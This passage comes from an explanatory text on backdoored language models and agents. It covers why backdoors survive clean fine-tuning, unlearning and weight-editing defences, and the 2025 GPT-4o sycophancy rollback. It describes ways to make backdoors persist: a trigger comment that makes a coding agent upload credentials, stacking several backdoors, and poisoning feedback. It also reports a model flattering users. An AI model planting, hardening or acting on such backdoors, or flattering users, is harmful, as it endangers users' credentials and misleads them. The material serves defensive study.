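A toy model has three weights, a backdoor gradient of (3, 4, 0) and a step size of 0.01. It currently gives the malicious command a probability of 80%, or a loss of 0.223. The table shows the effect of one training step for four possible clean gradients of about the same length.

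| Clean gradient | g_b·g_c | Change in backdoor loss | Probability of the command afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 5) | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| (−0.1, 0, 5) | −0.3 | +0.003 | 79.8% |
| (−3, 0, 4) | −9 | +0.09 | 73% |
| (3, 0, 4) | 9 | −0.09 | 88% |

With the gradient (0, 0, 5), the model learns as much from the clean data as in the other cases, but the only weight that changes is one the backdoor does not use. The gradient (−0.1, 0, 5) is almost perpendicular to the backdoor's, so one step hardly affects the backdoor. But if the gradients stayed the same for 100 steps, the backdoor's loss would rise by 0.3 and the probability of the command would fall to 59%.

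A word-count filter differs from a language model because ordinary mail contains the words whose scores the attacker changed, so each legitimate message containing "invoice" directly repairs that word's score. The rare surname in the earlier example, whose score stayed high because little new mail contained it, is the filter's closest equivalent to a backdoor trigger. Attackers can choose triggers for a language model that clean data will almost never contain, so clean training can weaken the backdoor only through weights that the backdoor shares with the model's normal behaviour.

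In Zhan and colleagues' models, the clean gradient had a slightly negative component along the backdoor's gradient at release (−0.121 in the 3B model, −0.079 in the 7B model and −0.135 in the 30B model), so the two were not quite perpendicular. Each clean step should therefore have weakened the backdoor a little, which fits the large drop during fine-tuning. Clean steps probably have this effect because the clean records teach the agent to issue ordinary commands in situations that otherwise look much like the triggered ones.

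The 7B model had the value closest to zero and kept more of its backdoor than the other two. But it had also learned the backdoor more firmly to begin with, so these three models are not enough to separate the two explanations.

Zhan and colleagues tried to separate them by making many variants of one model. Among variants whose gradients were nearly perpendicular at the start, attack success after clean fine-tuning ranged from 23% to 95%, depending on how firmly the model had learned the backdoor beforehand. The formula would predict little change in these variants after one step, but fine-tuning took 3,000 steps, and the gradients change as the weights move. The formula therefore helps explain why a clean update may miss a backdoor, but it is a poor way to forecast how much of the backdoor will remain after fine-tuning.

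### More training on old and new data

Zhan and colleagues found that training the 7B model for longer helped little unless the records were new. Another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 records lowered attack success only from 20% to 17%. From about that point, 800 more updates on the same records left attack success at 16%, while 3,100 updates on 4,871 records that the model had never seen lowered it to 2%.

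One possible explanation is that a model has little left to learn from records it has already seen several times. As its loss on them approaches zero, the clean gradient usually shrinks and the weights barely change. New records produce larger gradients, which disturb the backdoor more. The 30B model's training loss, for example, fell from about 0.22 to below 0.03 during the original fine-tuning.

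The comparison does not cleanly test this idea, because the new records showed agents failing to fix bugs, whereas the original records showed them succeeding. Training on failures could make the agent worse at its job, and Zhan and colleagues did not establish whether it did. Still, a developer who wants clean training to weaken a possible backdoor has some reason to prefer new data to more passes over the old.

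### How unevenly backdoors fade

Other experiments with ordinary fine-tuning have produced almost every outcome between complete removal of the backdoor and its complete survival. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, studied models that classify a text's sentiment as positive or negative. When the trigger was present, the backdoored models instead replied "sorry, I cannot answer that". The researchers fine-tuned the models on clean examples of the same task, then on programming and mathematics problems mixed with some of those examples.

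In the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, a plain backdoor worked 100% of the time at release and 70% after the first round of clean fine-tuning. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the success rate of the same kind of backdoor fell from 87% to 4%. In one with 1.5 billion parameters, it fell from 46% to zero.

Cui and colleagues summarise the losses for common types of backdoor as 50% to 70% after several rounds, but this only roughly describes very mixed results. One backdoor was written directly into the weights of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, without any poisoned training. It started out slightly stronger than the plain backdoor, and its success rate barely fell, from 53% at release to 52% after both rounds.

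The first round also favoured the defender, because the clean examples came from the task the attacker had targeted. Each one trained the model to answer "positive" or "negative" to a prompt that was the same as a triggered prompt but without the trigger. A developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does could choose such data only by luck.

Cui and colleagues also compared gradients. For the plain backdoor in the smallest model, they found a cosine similarity of 0.20, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction. This value is not comparable with the one in the formula above, because they calculated gradients with respect to the outputs of the model's last layer, while the formula uses gradients with respect to the weights. A positive value in the formula would mean that clean training strengthens the backdoor, whereas this backdoor weakened.

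Training on an unrelated task can leave much of a backdoor intact. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) planted one that made a model reveal its confidential instructions when the input reached a certain length, then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic. The attack still worked about 40% of the time, and the model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, nearly matching the 91.68% for a model that had never had a backdoor.

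All of these figures are for backdoors whose makers did nothing to help them last. Backdoors that an attacker has strengthened before release survive much better. In Zhan and colleagues' 7B model, attack success after both stages of clean training was 76% for the strengthened backdoor and 20% for the plain one.

Developers can also preserve a backdoor by accident when they try to preserve a model's existing skills. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a model with a strengthened backdoor on programming and mathematics alone. Attack success fell to 67%, but accuracy on the sentiment task fell to 81%. When they mixed in clean sentiment examples, a common way to stop a model from forgetting, accuracy was 88% and the backdoor worked every time. The clean examples apparently helped maintain whatever the backdoor shared with the original skill.

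### What a residual 7% means for an agent

A spam filter that wrongly blocks 7% of invoices is a nuisance, but unpaid senders can follow up. An agent that uploads login credentials can cause serious harm by doing it just once. The important figure for the agent is therefore the chance that the backdoor works at least once across all the times it encounters the trigger.

Suppose that each encounter has the same probability p of setting off the backdoor, independently of the others. The formula from the previous section then gives the chance of at least one success in n encounters:

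$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Encounters with the trigger | p = 2% | p = 7% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 7% | 20% |
| 10 | 18% | 52% | 89% |
| 50 | 64% | 97% | over 99.9% |

On these assumptions, a backdoor whose success rate clean training has cut from 100% to 7% is more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten encounters. Even the 2% rate that remained after training on new records gives the attacker a good chance of at least one success in 50 encounters.

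The independence assumption is doubtful, though. Zhan and colleagues tried each of their 100 partly completed tasks once and had the model choose the most probable next token every time, so the same input should always produce the same response. A 7% result therefore means that the trigger worked in seven of the 100 situations, not that it had a 7% chance of working in each.

An agent that meets the trigger ten times in the same situation would then issue the command either every time or never. The chance of at least one success would stay at 7% instead of rising to 52%. Real encounters probably fall in between, since an agent may read the same file several times while working on different tasks. In one of Hu and colleagues' runs, the backdoor also worked on far fewer prompts than the formula predicted.

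An attacker can get around this by reaching many agents once instead of one agent many times. If n agents each have a probability p of obeying the trigger, the expected number of successes is n × p, whether or not the encounters are independent. If 1,000 agents each read the trigger once, in situations like those in the experiment, about 70 will issue the upload command on average. An attacker who gets the comment into a popular code library could plausibly reach that many agents.

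Zhan and colleagues counted commands, not actual thefts. A restricted environment or a request for the user's approval might stop the command, as with Hu and colleagues' agents. Unlike most attempts to repair the model itself, such limits work even if the developer doesn't know about the backdoor.

Testing is a weaker safeguard. A developer who knew the trigger would need about 42 independent trials to have a 95% chance of seeing a backdoor that fires 7% of the time. Without the trigger, more trials would not help. During reinforcement learning, Zhan and colleagues repeatedly tested their models on the same 100 tasks without the trigger comment, and the upload command never appeared.

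The developer may therefore learn of the backdoor only after someone misuses the stolen credentials. Replacing the model prevents further leaks, but the attacker can keep using the stolen passwords and keys until their owner changes them.

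## Removing a backdoor without retraining from scratch

A developer who learns that a model is poisoned wants to remove what it learned from the poisoned data and keep the rest. For a word-count spam filter, that means subtracting the poisoned messages from the counts. Cao and Yang tried to extend this kind of subtraction to learning systems in general in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015), and "machine unlearning" has since become the name of a research field.

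Much of the interest in removing data's influence from a trained model comes from privacy law, since people can ask a company to delete their data after it has trained a model on it. Cao and Yang also point out that if an attacker pollutes an anomaly detector's training data, the detector isn't secure again until the influence of that data is removed.

### Learning as a set of sums

Their method puts a layer of sums between the training data and the model. The system computes K sums over its n training examples and then calculates the model from the sums alone:

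$$S_k=\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_k(z_i),\qquad \text{model}=h(S_1,\dots,S_K)$$

Here z_i is a training example, and each function g_k turns it into a number. To forget an example, the operator subtracts its contribution from each sum and recalculates the model.

Suppose a detector flags any web request whose length exceeds the average by more than three standard deviations. It needs only the number of requests, their total length and the total of their squared lengths. After 1,000 honest requests with an average of 50 characters and a standard deviation of 10, the limit is 80 characters. An attacker then sends 50 harmless requests of 200 characters each. The limit rises to about 157, and a malicious request of 150 characters gets through. Subtracting the 50 requests' contributions from the three totals brings the limit back to exactly 80.

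The subtraction takes the same work whether the detector has learned from a thousand honest requests or a billion, so its advantage over retraining grows with the amount of data. In this example, the corrected detector is also as accurate as a retrained one, because retraining would produce the same sums and therefore the same limit. Cao and Yang tested their method on four learning systems, including a spam filter, and found it effective and fast.

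They also wanted systems to forget a bad example's "lineage", the data derived from it, such as the wrong labels a poisoned filter gives to later mail.

According to Lehigh University's *New cybersecurity thinking, and a few well-placed calculations*, most learning systems can take a form that allows this kind of update. A large neural network is an awkward case. Each step of its training does use a sum, taken over a batch of examples B_t:

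$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\sum_{i\in B_t}\nabla\ell(\theta_t;z_i)$$

A developer who had saved every gradient could subtract a poisoned example's contribution to the weight update at step t. But that contribution changed the weights used to compute every later gradient, so correcting them all means repeating the training from step t onwards.

### Splitting the data to limit the retraining

In 2021, Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA to reduce the retraining needed to remove an example. The operator divides the training data into shards, trains one model on each shard and lets the models vote on every answer. Each model trains on its shard one slice at a time, and the operator saves a checkpoint after each slice. To remove an example, the operator returns the model trained on it to the checkpoint before that example's slice and retrains from there. In *MUBox*, Li, Thuraisingham and Wei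 (2025) compare 23 unlearning methods and count only SISA and full retraining as exact.

SISA saves a lot of work when someone asks a company to delete a single record. It saves much less when an attacker has scattered poison through the whole dataset. If k poisoned examples fall at random into N shards, the share of shards that contain at least one is on average

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{k}$$

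With 20 shards, one poisoned example affects 5% of them and ten affect about 40%. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 documents were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor. That many would almost certainly affect all 20 shards, or about 92 if there were 100.

Sharding might instead help by preventing the backdoor. If 250 poisoned documents were spread over 20 shards, each shard would get about 12, and in the same experiments 100 documents were too few to plant the backdoor in a model of any size. An attacker might therefore need about 20 times as many documents. But nobody seems to have built a large language model this way. Each of the 20 models would learn from only a twentieth of the text and would probably be much weaker, and the operator would have to run all 20 to produce every word. Sharding also doesn't help with a model already trained as a single network.

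### Approximate unlearning and its failures

Most research on large networks therefore settles for an approximation. Let D be all the training data, F the part to forget and R the rest. Let A be the training procedure and U the unlearning procedure. Both involve some randomness, so each can produce many different models. Unlearning is (ε, δ)-approximate if, for every set T of possible models,

$$P[U(A(D),D,F)\in T]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[A(R)\in T]+\delta$$

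The right-hand side describes a model that was never trained on the data. If ε and δ are both zero, unlearning is exact. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, any result is at most about 11% more likely after unlearning than after retraining without the data. Many methods for deep networks have no proof that they meet any such limit, so researchers have to test them.

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods under conditions that favoured the defender. Each method had the complete list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. The first method trains the model further on the clean data, and the second does the same but adds random noise to each step. The third runs training backwards on the poisoned examples to undo their effect, and the fourth combines this with ordinary training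 on clean data. Two more change only the last few layers. The last two are SCRUB, in which the model learns from a "teacher" model, and SSD, which weakens the weights that matter most for the poisoned data.

The researchers used an image classifier and a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters that they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews. In one attack, altered training images made the image classifier less accurate on every kind of image. The table shows its accuracy on ten kinds of image after the attacker poisoned 1,250 of its 50,000 training images.

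| Treatment | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| Training backwards on the poison | 10.0% |
| Retraining the last layers | 43.3% |
| Training the last layers further | 63.8% |
| SCRUB | 84.2% |
| Training further on clean data | 86.7% |
| Retraining from scratch without the poison | 89.2% |

Ordinary training on clean data recovered most of the lost accuracy, while gradient ascent left the classifier no better than guessing. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that SCRUB completely fails against this attack, but that seems inconsistent with their own figures.

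Hidden harm was harder to remove. The researchers planted a backdoor in GPT-2 triggered by a word such as "Disney" in a review, and none of the methods they tried removed it. Training backwards reduced the effect of a targeted attack on the image classifier but brought no similar improvement in GPT-2. Noisy training lowered GPT-2's ordinary accuracy by 10%.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also built a more sensitive test of whether a model has forgotten. They added faint random noise ξ to some training examples and kept a record of it. After unlearning, they calculated the gradient g of the model's loss with respect to each original example, and compared it with the noise:

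$$I=\frac{g\cdot\xi}{\sigma\,\lVert g\rVert}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For a model that had never encountered the noise, I would average zero with a standard deviation of 1. Over 750 poisoned images, the average would then rarely stray more than 0.07 from zero, so even a weak trace shows up. Most of the unlearning methods did well on a standard test, which guesses from the loss on an example whether the model trained on it. None of them fully passed the noise test. A company that relied on the standard test could believe it had removed data that still influenced its model.

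One of the paper's explanations, which resembles Zhan and colleagues' gradient argument, is that poison moves the weights in directions almost perpendicular to those of clean training. The other is that poison moves the weights further than the same amount of ordinary data does, and 10% of the original computation is too little to move them back. Pawelczyk and colleagues found support for both, but only in simple linear models, some of which used the image classifier's features.

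The title of their paper overstates its results. Some methods did remove much of the harm from some attacks, but none worked reliably across attacks and models. Li and colleagues found the same inconsistency among the methods they tested on image classifiers, where success at removing poison depended heavily on the type of attack. A developer who does not know the type of attack therefore has no good way to choose a method.

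### When the developer finds only some of the poison

A complete list of poisoned examples is hard to obtain. Suppose an attacker plants 1,250 documents in a pretraining collection and the developer finds 1,000 of them. If the developer deletes those and retrains from scratch, which is the most expensive repair available, the remaining 250 may be enough to recreate the backdoor.

Experiments on image classifiers show that retraining can fail to remove an attack's effect when the defender has found only some of the poisoned images. In one set, the attacker had altered only 1% of the training images, and the effect survived retraining even when the defender had found 80% of them. In another set, where the defender had found anywhere from one poisoned image to all of them, retraining without the known poison removed only about 41% of the effect on average. SSD removed 83% but lowered accuracy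 by 5.7%. A more careful search for its settings raised the removal to 94% and reduced the accuracy loss to 1.4%.

SSD is a rough edit, but it can work better than retraining when the defender has not found all the poison, because retraining learns from whatever poison is left. SSD instead weakens the weights that the known poisoned examples rely on, and undiscovered examples with the same trigger probably rely on the same weights. With a simple visual trigger, SSD has removed a backdoor when the defender knew only 10% of the altered images. It did not fully remove the subtler poison that Pawelczyk and colleagues put into their image classifier, even when given every poisoned example.

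### Planting a known backdoor to dislodge an unknown one

Someone who has downloaded a poisoned model usually has none of the poisoned examples. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied a defence for this situation in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. The defender plants a second backdoor with a trigger they choose, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that this also removes the unknown backdoor.

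Both backdoors teach the agent to notice a special condition, interrupt the user's task and do something else, so they may share some weights. If they do, overwriting one may damage the other.

The researchers used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, as an agent in simulated everyday, office and banking tasks. A trigger could be the user's location (such as Reykjavik), a range of internet addresses, the language of the request or a formal style of writing. The agent might respond by deleting a folder, emailing a file to an outsider or transferring money. With each backdoor, the agent also learned to write a recognition phrase first, such as "Magic location detected!", so the researchers could measure separately whether it detected the trigger and whether it carried out the attack.

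Huang and colleagues first planted a backdoor to stand in for an attacker's. It worked on nearly every task that contained its trigger and almost never on tasks that didn't. They then planted the defender's backdoor, always with a different trigger and action. Finally, they fine-tuned the model on examples of the agent behaving properly on tasks that contained the defender's trigger. All of this fitted on a single GPU, so it took far less compute than pretraining.

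The paper introduces the defender's backdoor as one with a benign response, but in the experiments its actions came from the same list as the attacker's, so a "defensive" backdoor might transfer money. A real defender would presumably choose a harmless action, but a backdoor with a harmless action might not remove the attacker's as well.

According to the abstract, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones "across 115 experiments". But that percentage is based on 100 experiments. It leaves out 15 in which the defender's backdoor failed to take hold, according to the appendix. The original backdoor was erased in 56 experiments, or 49% of all 115.

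| Attacker's backdoor after planting the defender's | Experiments | Share of the 100 valid attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 56 | 56% |
| Rerouted | 19 | 19% |
| Partly survived | 10 | 10% |
| Persisted | 15 | 15% |
| Defender's backdoor failed to take hold | 15 | not counted |

Leaving out the failures is reasonable, because defenders know their own trigger and can test it and try again if it does not work. But some of the labels are generous. "Erased" means that the attack succeeded on fewer than 5% of triggered tasks, so it sometimes still worked. Huang and colleagues also found cases in this group where the attacker's trigger no longer produced the recognition phrase but still set off the defender's action.

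"Rerouted" means that the agent still recognised the attacker's trigger but no longer carried out the attacker's action. In 8 of the 19 cases, the attacker's trigger set off the defender's action at least half the time. This happened mostly when the attacker's and defender's triggers were of the same type, such as two languages, and the attacker's backdoor never persisted when the types matched. However, defenders normally don't know which type of trigger the attacker used, so they can't choose a matching one.

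### How much the unlearning step adds

Huang and colleagues report that they then removed almost all the surviving backdoors by training the model to ignore the defender's trigger. The detailed results cover 40 runs. In 22 runs, the model learned to carry on with the user's task as if the trigger were absent, and the attacker's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of those. In the other 18, the model learned to announce the trigger and decline to act on it, and the attacker's success rate ended below 5% in 14 of those.

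In a disproportionate number of the 40 runs, the attacker's backdoor had already failed to persist, so these figures do not measure how well the last step removes a stubborn backdoor. The procedure as a whole clearly did well, with 35 of the 40 runs ending below 5%, but the share of surviving backdoors that the last step removed is less certain than "almost all" suggests.

Huang and colleagues also report no runs in which they gave their poisoned models the same amount of clean training without planting anything. This comparison is important because ordinary clean fine-tuning was enough to remove most of Zhan and colleagues' backdoors, so some of the 56 erasures might have happened anyway.

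Planting a backdoor can itself damage an agent's ability to do ordinary tasks. The researchers tried seven combinations of trigger and action at several learning rates. At their default rate, two of the seven left the agent able to complete at most 4% of its ordinary tasks, although slightly lower and higher rates did much less damage. A defender would have to check the agent's normal work after each stage.

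Attackers could weaken the defence by planting several backdoors together. When a model contained two to four, planting the defender's backdoor erased only 28 of 78, or 36%. In 21 follow-up cases, unlearning the defender's backdoor brought 19 of the attacker's below a 5% success rate. But when the researchers assumed that the defender knew one of the attacker's triggers and removed that backdoor directly, 8 of 60 others remained above 5%. One of them, which made the model send money when the user wrote in French, still worked every time.

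The origin of the attacker's training examples also mattered. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had strongly resisted the defence and planted them again using example conversations written by a different language model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but the defence erased four of the five. Five cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that two backdoors with the same trigger, action and initial success rate can differ greatly in how long they last, for reasons a defender cannot observe.

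The researchers also looked inside one repaired model with a tool that translates the activations in each layer into the words they make more likely. When given the attacker's trigger, an internet address, the model now did what the user asked, but words related to the trigger still appeared among the top ten candidates in its middle layers. The model apparently still recognised the trigger to some extent but no longer acted on it. It is unknown whether later training could make the model act on the trigger again, though the insults that returned after "pirate training" are a reason to worry.

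A real defender could not carry out that inspection, because it requires the attacker's trigger. The defender can test the planted backdoor instead. Unlearning reduced the planted backdoor's success rate to 2% or less in all 40 runs, including the five in which the attacker's backdoor still worked at least 5% of the time. A model that passes the test therefore gives the defender some reason to think that a hidden backdoor is weaker than before, but no evidence that it is gone.

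### Editing the weights when the trigger is known

Repair is more precise once the trigger is known. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, October 2026) introduced NEEDLE, which changes the weights directly, without further training. It needs neither the poisoned data nor a clean copy of the model.

NEEDLE starts from a difference in activations, much as Anthropic's probe for sleeper agents did. Kim and colleagues run the model on 100 prompts with the trigger and the same 100 without it. Subtracting the average activations gives, after a small adjustment, a direction b of length 1 that represents the backdoor. The simplest edit would stop each layer from adding anything along that direction. If a layer's output is w, the edited output would be

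$$w'=w-(b\cdot w)\,b$$

Unfortunately, the backdoor direction overlaps with the directions that make a model refuse harmful requests. When the researchers applied the simple edit to one model, its rate of harmful answers rose by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE therefore finds four directions associated with refusal and takes u, the part of b that is perpendicular to all of them. It then subtracts along u instead:

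$$w'=w-\frac{b\cdot w}{\lVert u\rVert^{2}}\,u$$

A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Let refusal be the direction (1, 0), the backdoor direction (0.6, 0.8) and the layer's output (2, 1). The simple edit gives (0.8, −0.6), which has no backdoor component, but its refusal component has fallen from 2 to 0.8. NEEDLE's edit gives (2, −1.5), which also has no backdoor component and keeps the refusal component at 2. NEEDLE makes this change in layers 12 to 34 and corrects for small shifts that build up from one layer to the next. In the same model, the full method raised the rate of harmful answers by 6 points instead of 14.

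Kim and colleagues tested NEEDLE on two models with 4 billion parameters, Gemma and Qwen. They gave each model six backdoors in turn, which made it insult the user, refuse an innocent request or insert a secret key into code. They compared NEEDLE with four kinds of fine-tuning. One used 100 clean examples, and another used the same examples with the trigger added to each prompt. The other two were CROW, which encourages neighbouring layers to behave consistently, and BD-VAX, which uses deliberately backdoored copies of a model to find suspicious components. The table gives averages over the six backdoors. A negative capability loss means the model improved.

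| Method | Gemma: attack success | Gemma: capability loss | Qwen: attack success | Qwen: capability loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | – | 99.1% | – |
| NEEDLE | 1.7% | 0.5% | 5.0% | 0.7% |
| Clean examples | 69.3% | −0.8% | 65.4% | −2.0% |
| Clean examples with the trigger | 29.4% | −0.7% | 29.6% | −1.9% |
| CROW | 5.0% | 14.8% | 63.3% | 4.5% |
| BD-VAX | 37.6% | −1.6% | 27.8% | −3.9% |

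NEEDLE has the lowest average attack success for both models and does little damage, but three of the methods it was compared with did not use the trigger. The fairest comparison is with fine-tuning on triggered prompts, where the averages are misleading. On the insult and refusal backdoors, this simple method reduced attack success to 1% or less in every case, while NEEDLE left it as high as 15.5%.

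The rival method's poor average comes entirely from the backdoor that inserts a secret key. The rival left that attack's success rate between 84% and 91.5%, while NEEDLE reduced it to zero. This backdoor responds only to requests for code. Kim and colleagues used coding prompts to find NEEDLE's backdoor direction, but for the rival method they fine-tuned on general prompts, and probably few of those asked for code. A defender who knew about the key would naturally add the trigger to coding requests instead, and might get much better results.

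NEEDLE's clearer advantage is that it changes the model's other behavior less. Before treatment, the models with refusal backdoors gave harmful answers to between 1% and 7% of harmful requests. Fine-tuning on triggered prompts raised that range to between 19% and 23%, while NEEDLE raised it to between 3% and 16%. NEEDLE also cut the success rate of an insult backdoor from 100% to 0.5% on a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters.

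A defender who knows the trigger can check the repair. Kim and colleagues tried 200 triggered prompts for each backdoor, so if none succeeds, the true success rate on similar prompts is probably below 1.5%. This check covers only the known trigger. If the attacker planted two backdoors, removing one might leave the other untouched, as happened with the agent that still sent money in French. The researchers also did not test whether an erased backdoor returns after further training.

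Finding the trigger is still the hard part, because Qin, Hua and colleagues could recover triggers only from toy backdoors. NEEDLE would therefore be most useful after an incident that exposes the trigger, for example when a developer finds the comment that made a coding agent upload its credentials.

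## The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025: what returning to an old version costs

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. The fault came from OpenAI's own training choices rather than from poisoning. The case is still relevant because restoring an old version takes the same work whatever went wrong with the new one, and OpenAI documented this rollback well.

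### Five days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, highlighted a Reddit user with an obviously worthless business idea. ChatGPT called the idea genius and recommended investing $30,000 in it.

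OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday, as Fortune reported, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the update was "100% rolled back for free users" and that paying users would hopefully follow later that day.

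Changing the system prompt was quick because it left the weights alone, and OpenAI says it reduced much of the harm. But the model still tended to flatter people. In The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin points out that once fine-tuning has made a model sycophantic, the behaviour is in its weights and nobody can simply switch it off. A new prompt also helps only against a known fault, and the owner of a backdoored model doesn't know what to forbid.

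The rollback could not help people who had already acted on bad advice. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and some of them had the faulty version for up to five days.

### How ordinary feedback caused the fault

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each response with several reward signals, which measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The company has not published its formula, but a simple way to combine such signals is a weighted sum. If signal k gives response y the score r_k(y) and has weight w_k, the total reward is

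$$R(y)=\sum_k w_k\,r_k(y)$$

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These clicks are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them.

Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal, based entirely on honest clicks, gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the total weight, the frank answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.58. If it has 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65, and training makes flattery more likely.

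An attacker with thousands of accounts could also use the thumbs buttons, which resemble Gmail's "Not Spam" button, to reward a particular kind of answer. OpenAI does not suggest that anyone did this in April 2025.

The update also changed ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and how recent its data were. OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Developers can't test every combination, because ten changes that can each be on or off give 1,024 possible models.

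OpenAI tested the combined model before launch. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time. The company then tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The measures in such trials included thumbs clicks, users' preferences between pairs of answers, and their patterns of use. OpenAI therefore judged the model partly by the same kind of feedback that had probably pushed it towards flattery. Kaspersky's researchers created a similar blind spot when they poisoned their test sample in the same proportion as their training sample.

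Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to positive results from users and launched it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The flattery was obvious enough that by Saturday, a day after the release was complete, Altman had acknowledged that the model "glazes too much", slang for praising excessively.

### What a rollback needs and what it discards

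To roll back a model, an operator needs a saved copy of an earlier version, good reason to think that the copy predates the harm, and enough computing capacity to serve it. OpenAI had served the previous version to everyone until a few days earlier, so it had the weights and knew that they worked at full scale. It still spent about a day on the change to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. A version from a year earlier might have needed software or hardware that the company had since replaced.

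It is less certain that the old version predated the harm. In a post quoted by Fortune, Altman blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" for the annoying personality, so the restored version may have been somewhat sycophantic too. OpenAI describes the restored version's responses only as "more balanced". A partial reduction is good enough for flattery, but an older version with a backdoor that uploads login credentials would still be dangerous even if the trigger worked only 7% of the time.

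A rollback also discards every good change since the saved version. According to The Decoder, the April update was meant to improve GPT-4o's skills in mathematics, science and engineering and to refine when it saved memories. The rollback removed any progress on these along with the flattery.

This loss was small because OpenAI updated GPT-4o slowly. It had released five major updates in about a year and had to withdraw only the latest. Each update also involved new post-training, so OpenAI could try to recover the good changes by repeating that stage with different reward signals, without repeating pretraining.

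The rollback worked mainly because the harm was visible within days, while the previous version was still recent and reasonably sound. If the update had contained a backdoor with a rare trigger, OpenAI could have monitored ordinary conversations for the same two days and noticed nothing wrong.

### Rolling back a model that changes every five hours

Cursor's coding model Composer changes much faster than GPT-4o did. Jackson and colleagues can produce a new version from users' reactions and test it for significant regressions in about five hours.

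If poison enters one update and somebody notices the harm T hours later, the number of versions to discard is about

$$N=\frac{T}{5}$$

The table gives this number for several delays. It also shows how many tests the operator needs to find the first bad version, if a test can reliably reveal the harm.

| Harm found after | Versions to discard | Tests to find the first bad version |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 14 | 4 |
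| 30 days | 144 | 8 |
| 90 days | 432 | 9 |
| 180 days | 864 | 10 |

These are upper limits, because Cursor ships updates "as often as" every five hours. With one update a day, a 90-day delay would affect 90 versions.

The operator needs few tests because testing the middle version halves the search each time. If that version shows the bad behaviour, the fault began there or earlier, and if not, it began later. This works only if the operator can provoke the bad behaviour, which for a backdoor requires the trigger.

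Even when an operator can test with the trigger, the first version that misbehaves may not be the first poisoned one. In one run by Hu and colleagues, the trigger rarely worked until after clean fine-tuning. A cautious operator would therefore restore a version earlier than the last one that passed the tests.

A rollback requires saved copies of old versions. If a model has a trillion weights and each takes one byte, one version fills a terabyte, and 90 days of versions at Cursor's fastest pace fill 432 terabytes. To save space, an operator might keep every version for a month and only one a week after that. Rolling back to a weekly copy could then discard up to an extra week of good updates.

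Those updates can be worth keeping. Jackson and colleagues compared versions of Composer 1.5 on real users and found that this kind of training increased the share of its edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28%, reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%, and reduced delays by 10.3%.

### Replaying the good updates

An operator can try to keep the good updates by restoring the last clean version, deleting the poisoned examples and repeating the later training. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes a way to do this exactly. During the original training, the system writes a 32-byte record for each small batch and keeps an ordered list of the examples. To remove some examples, it returns to a checkpoint and repeats the same steps, leaving the places of the removed examples empty because filling them with other data would change every later batch.

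The researchers got bit-for-bit exact results on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using a single GPU and keeping the software fixed. Leading developers train on many thousands of chips at once, where repeating every calculation identically is much harder.

The cost of a replay depends on when the model first encountered the poison. If k poisoned examples fall at random points in a training run, the earliest comes on average 1/(k + 1) of the way through. The share of the run that the operator must repeat is therefore

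$$\frac{k}{k+1}$$

That is half the run for one example, 91% for ten, and 99.6% for 250. A replay saves a lot of work if all the poison arrived recently, but almost none if the attacker scattered it through the data.

Composer poses a further problem because its training data include its own responses. Jackson and colleagues try to train each version only on responses that version generated. They explain that training on another version's responses is harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

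Suppose an attacker poisons the first of 14 updates. The operator removes it and replays the other 13, but poisoned versions of Composer wrote the training responses for all 13. An exact replay would train on all of those responses. Some may contain the planted behaviour even though no attacker touched them, and others may be harmless but unlike anything the clean model would have written.

One standard correction multiplies each response's influence by the ratio of its probabilities under the two models:

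$$\rho=\frac{\pi_{\text{clean}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{poisoned}}(y\mid x)}$$

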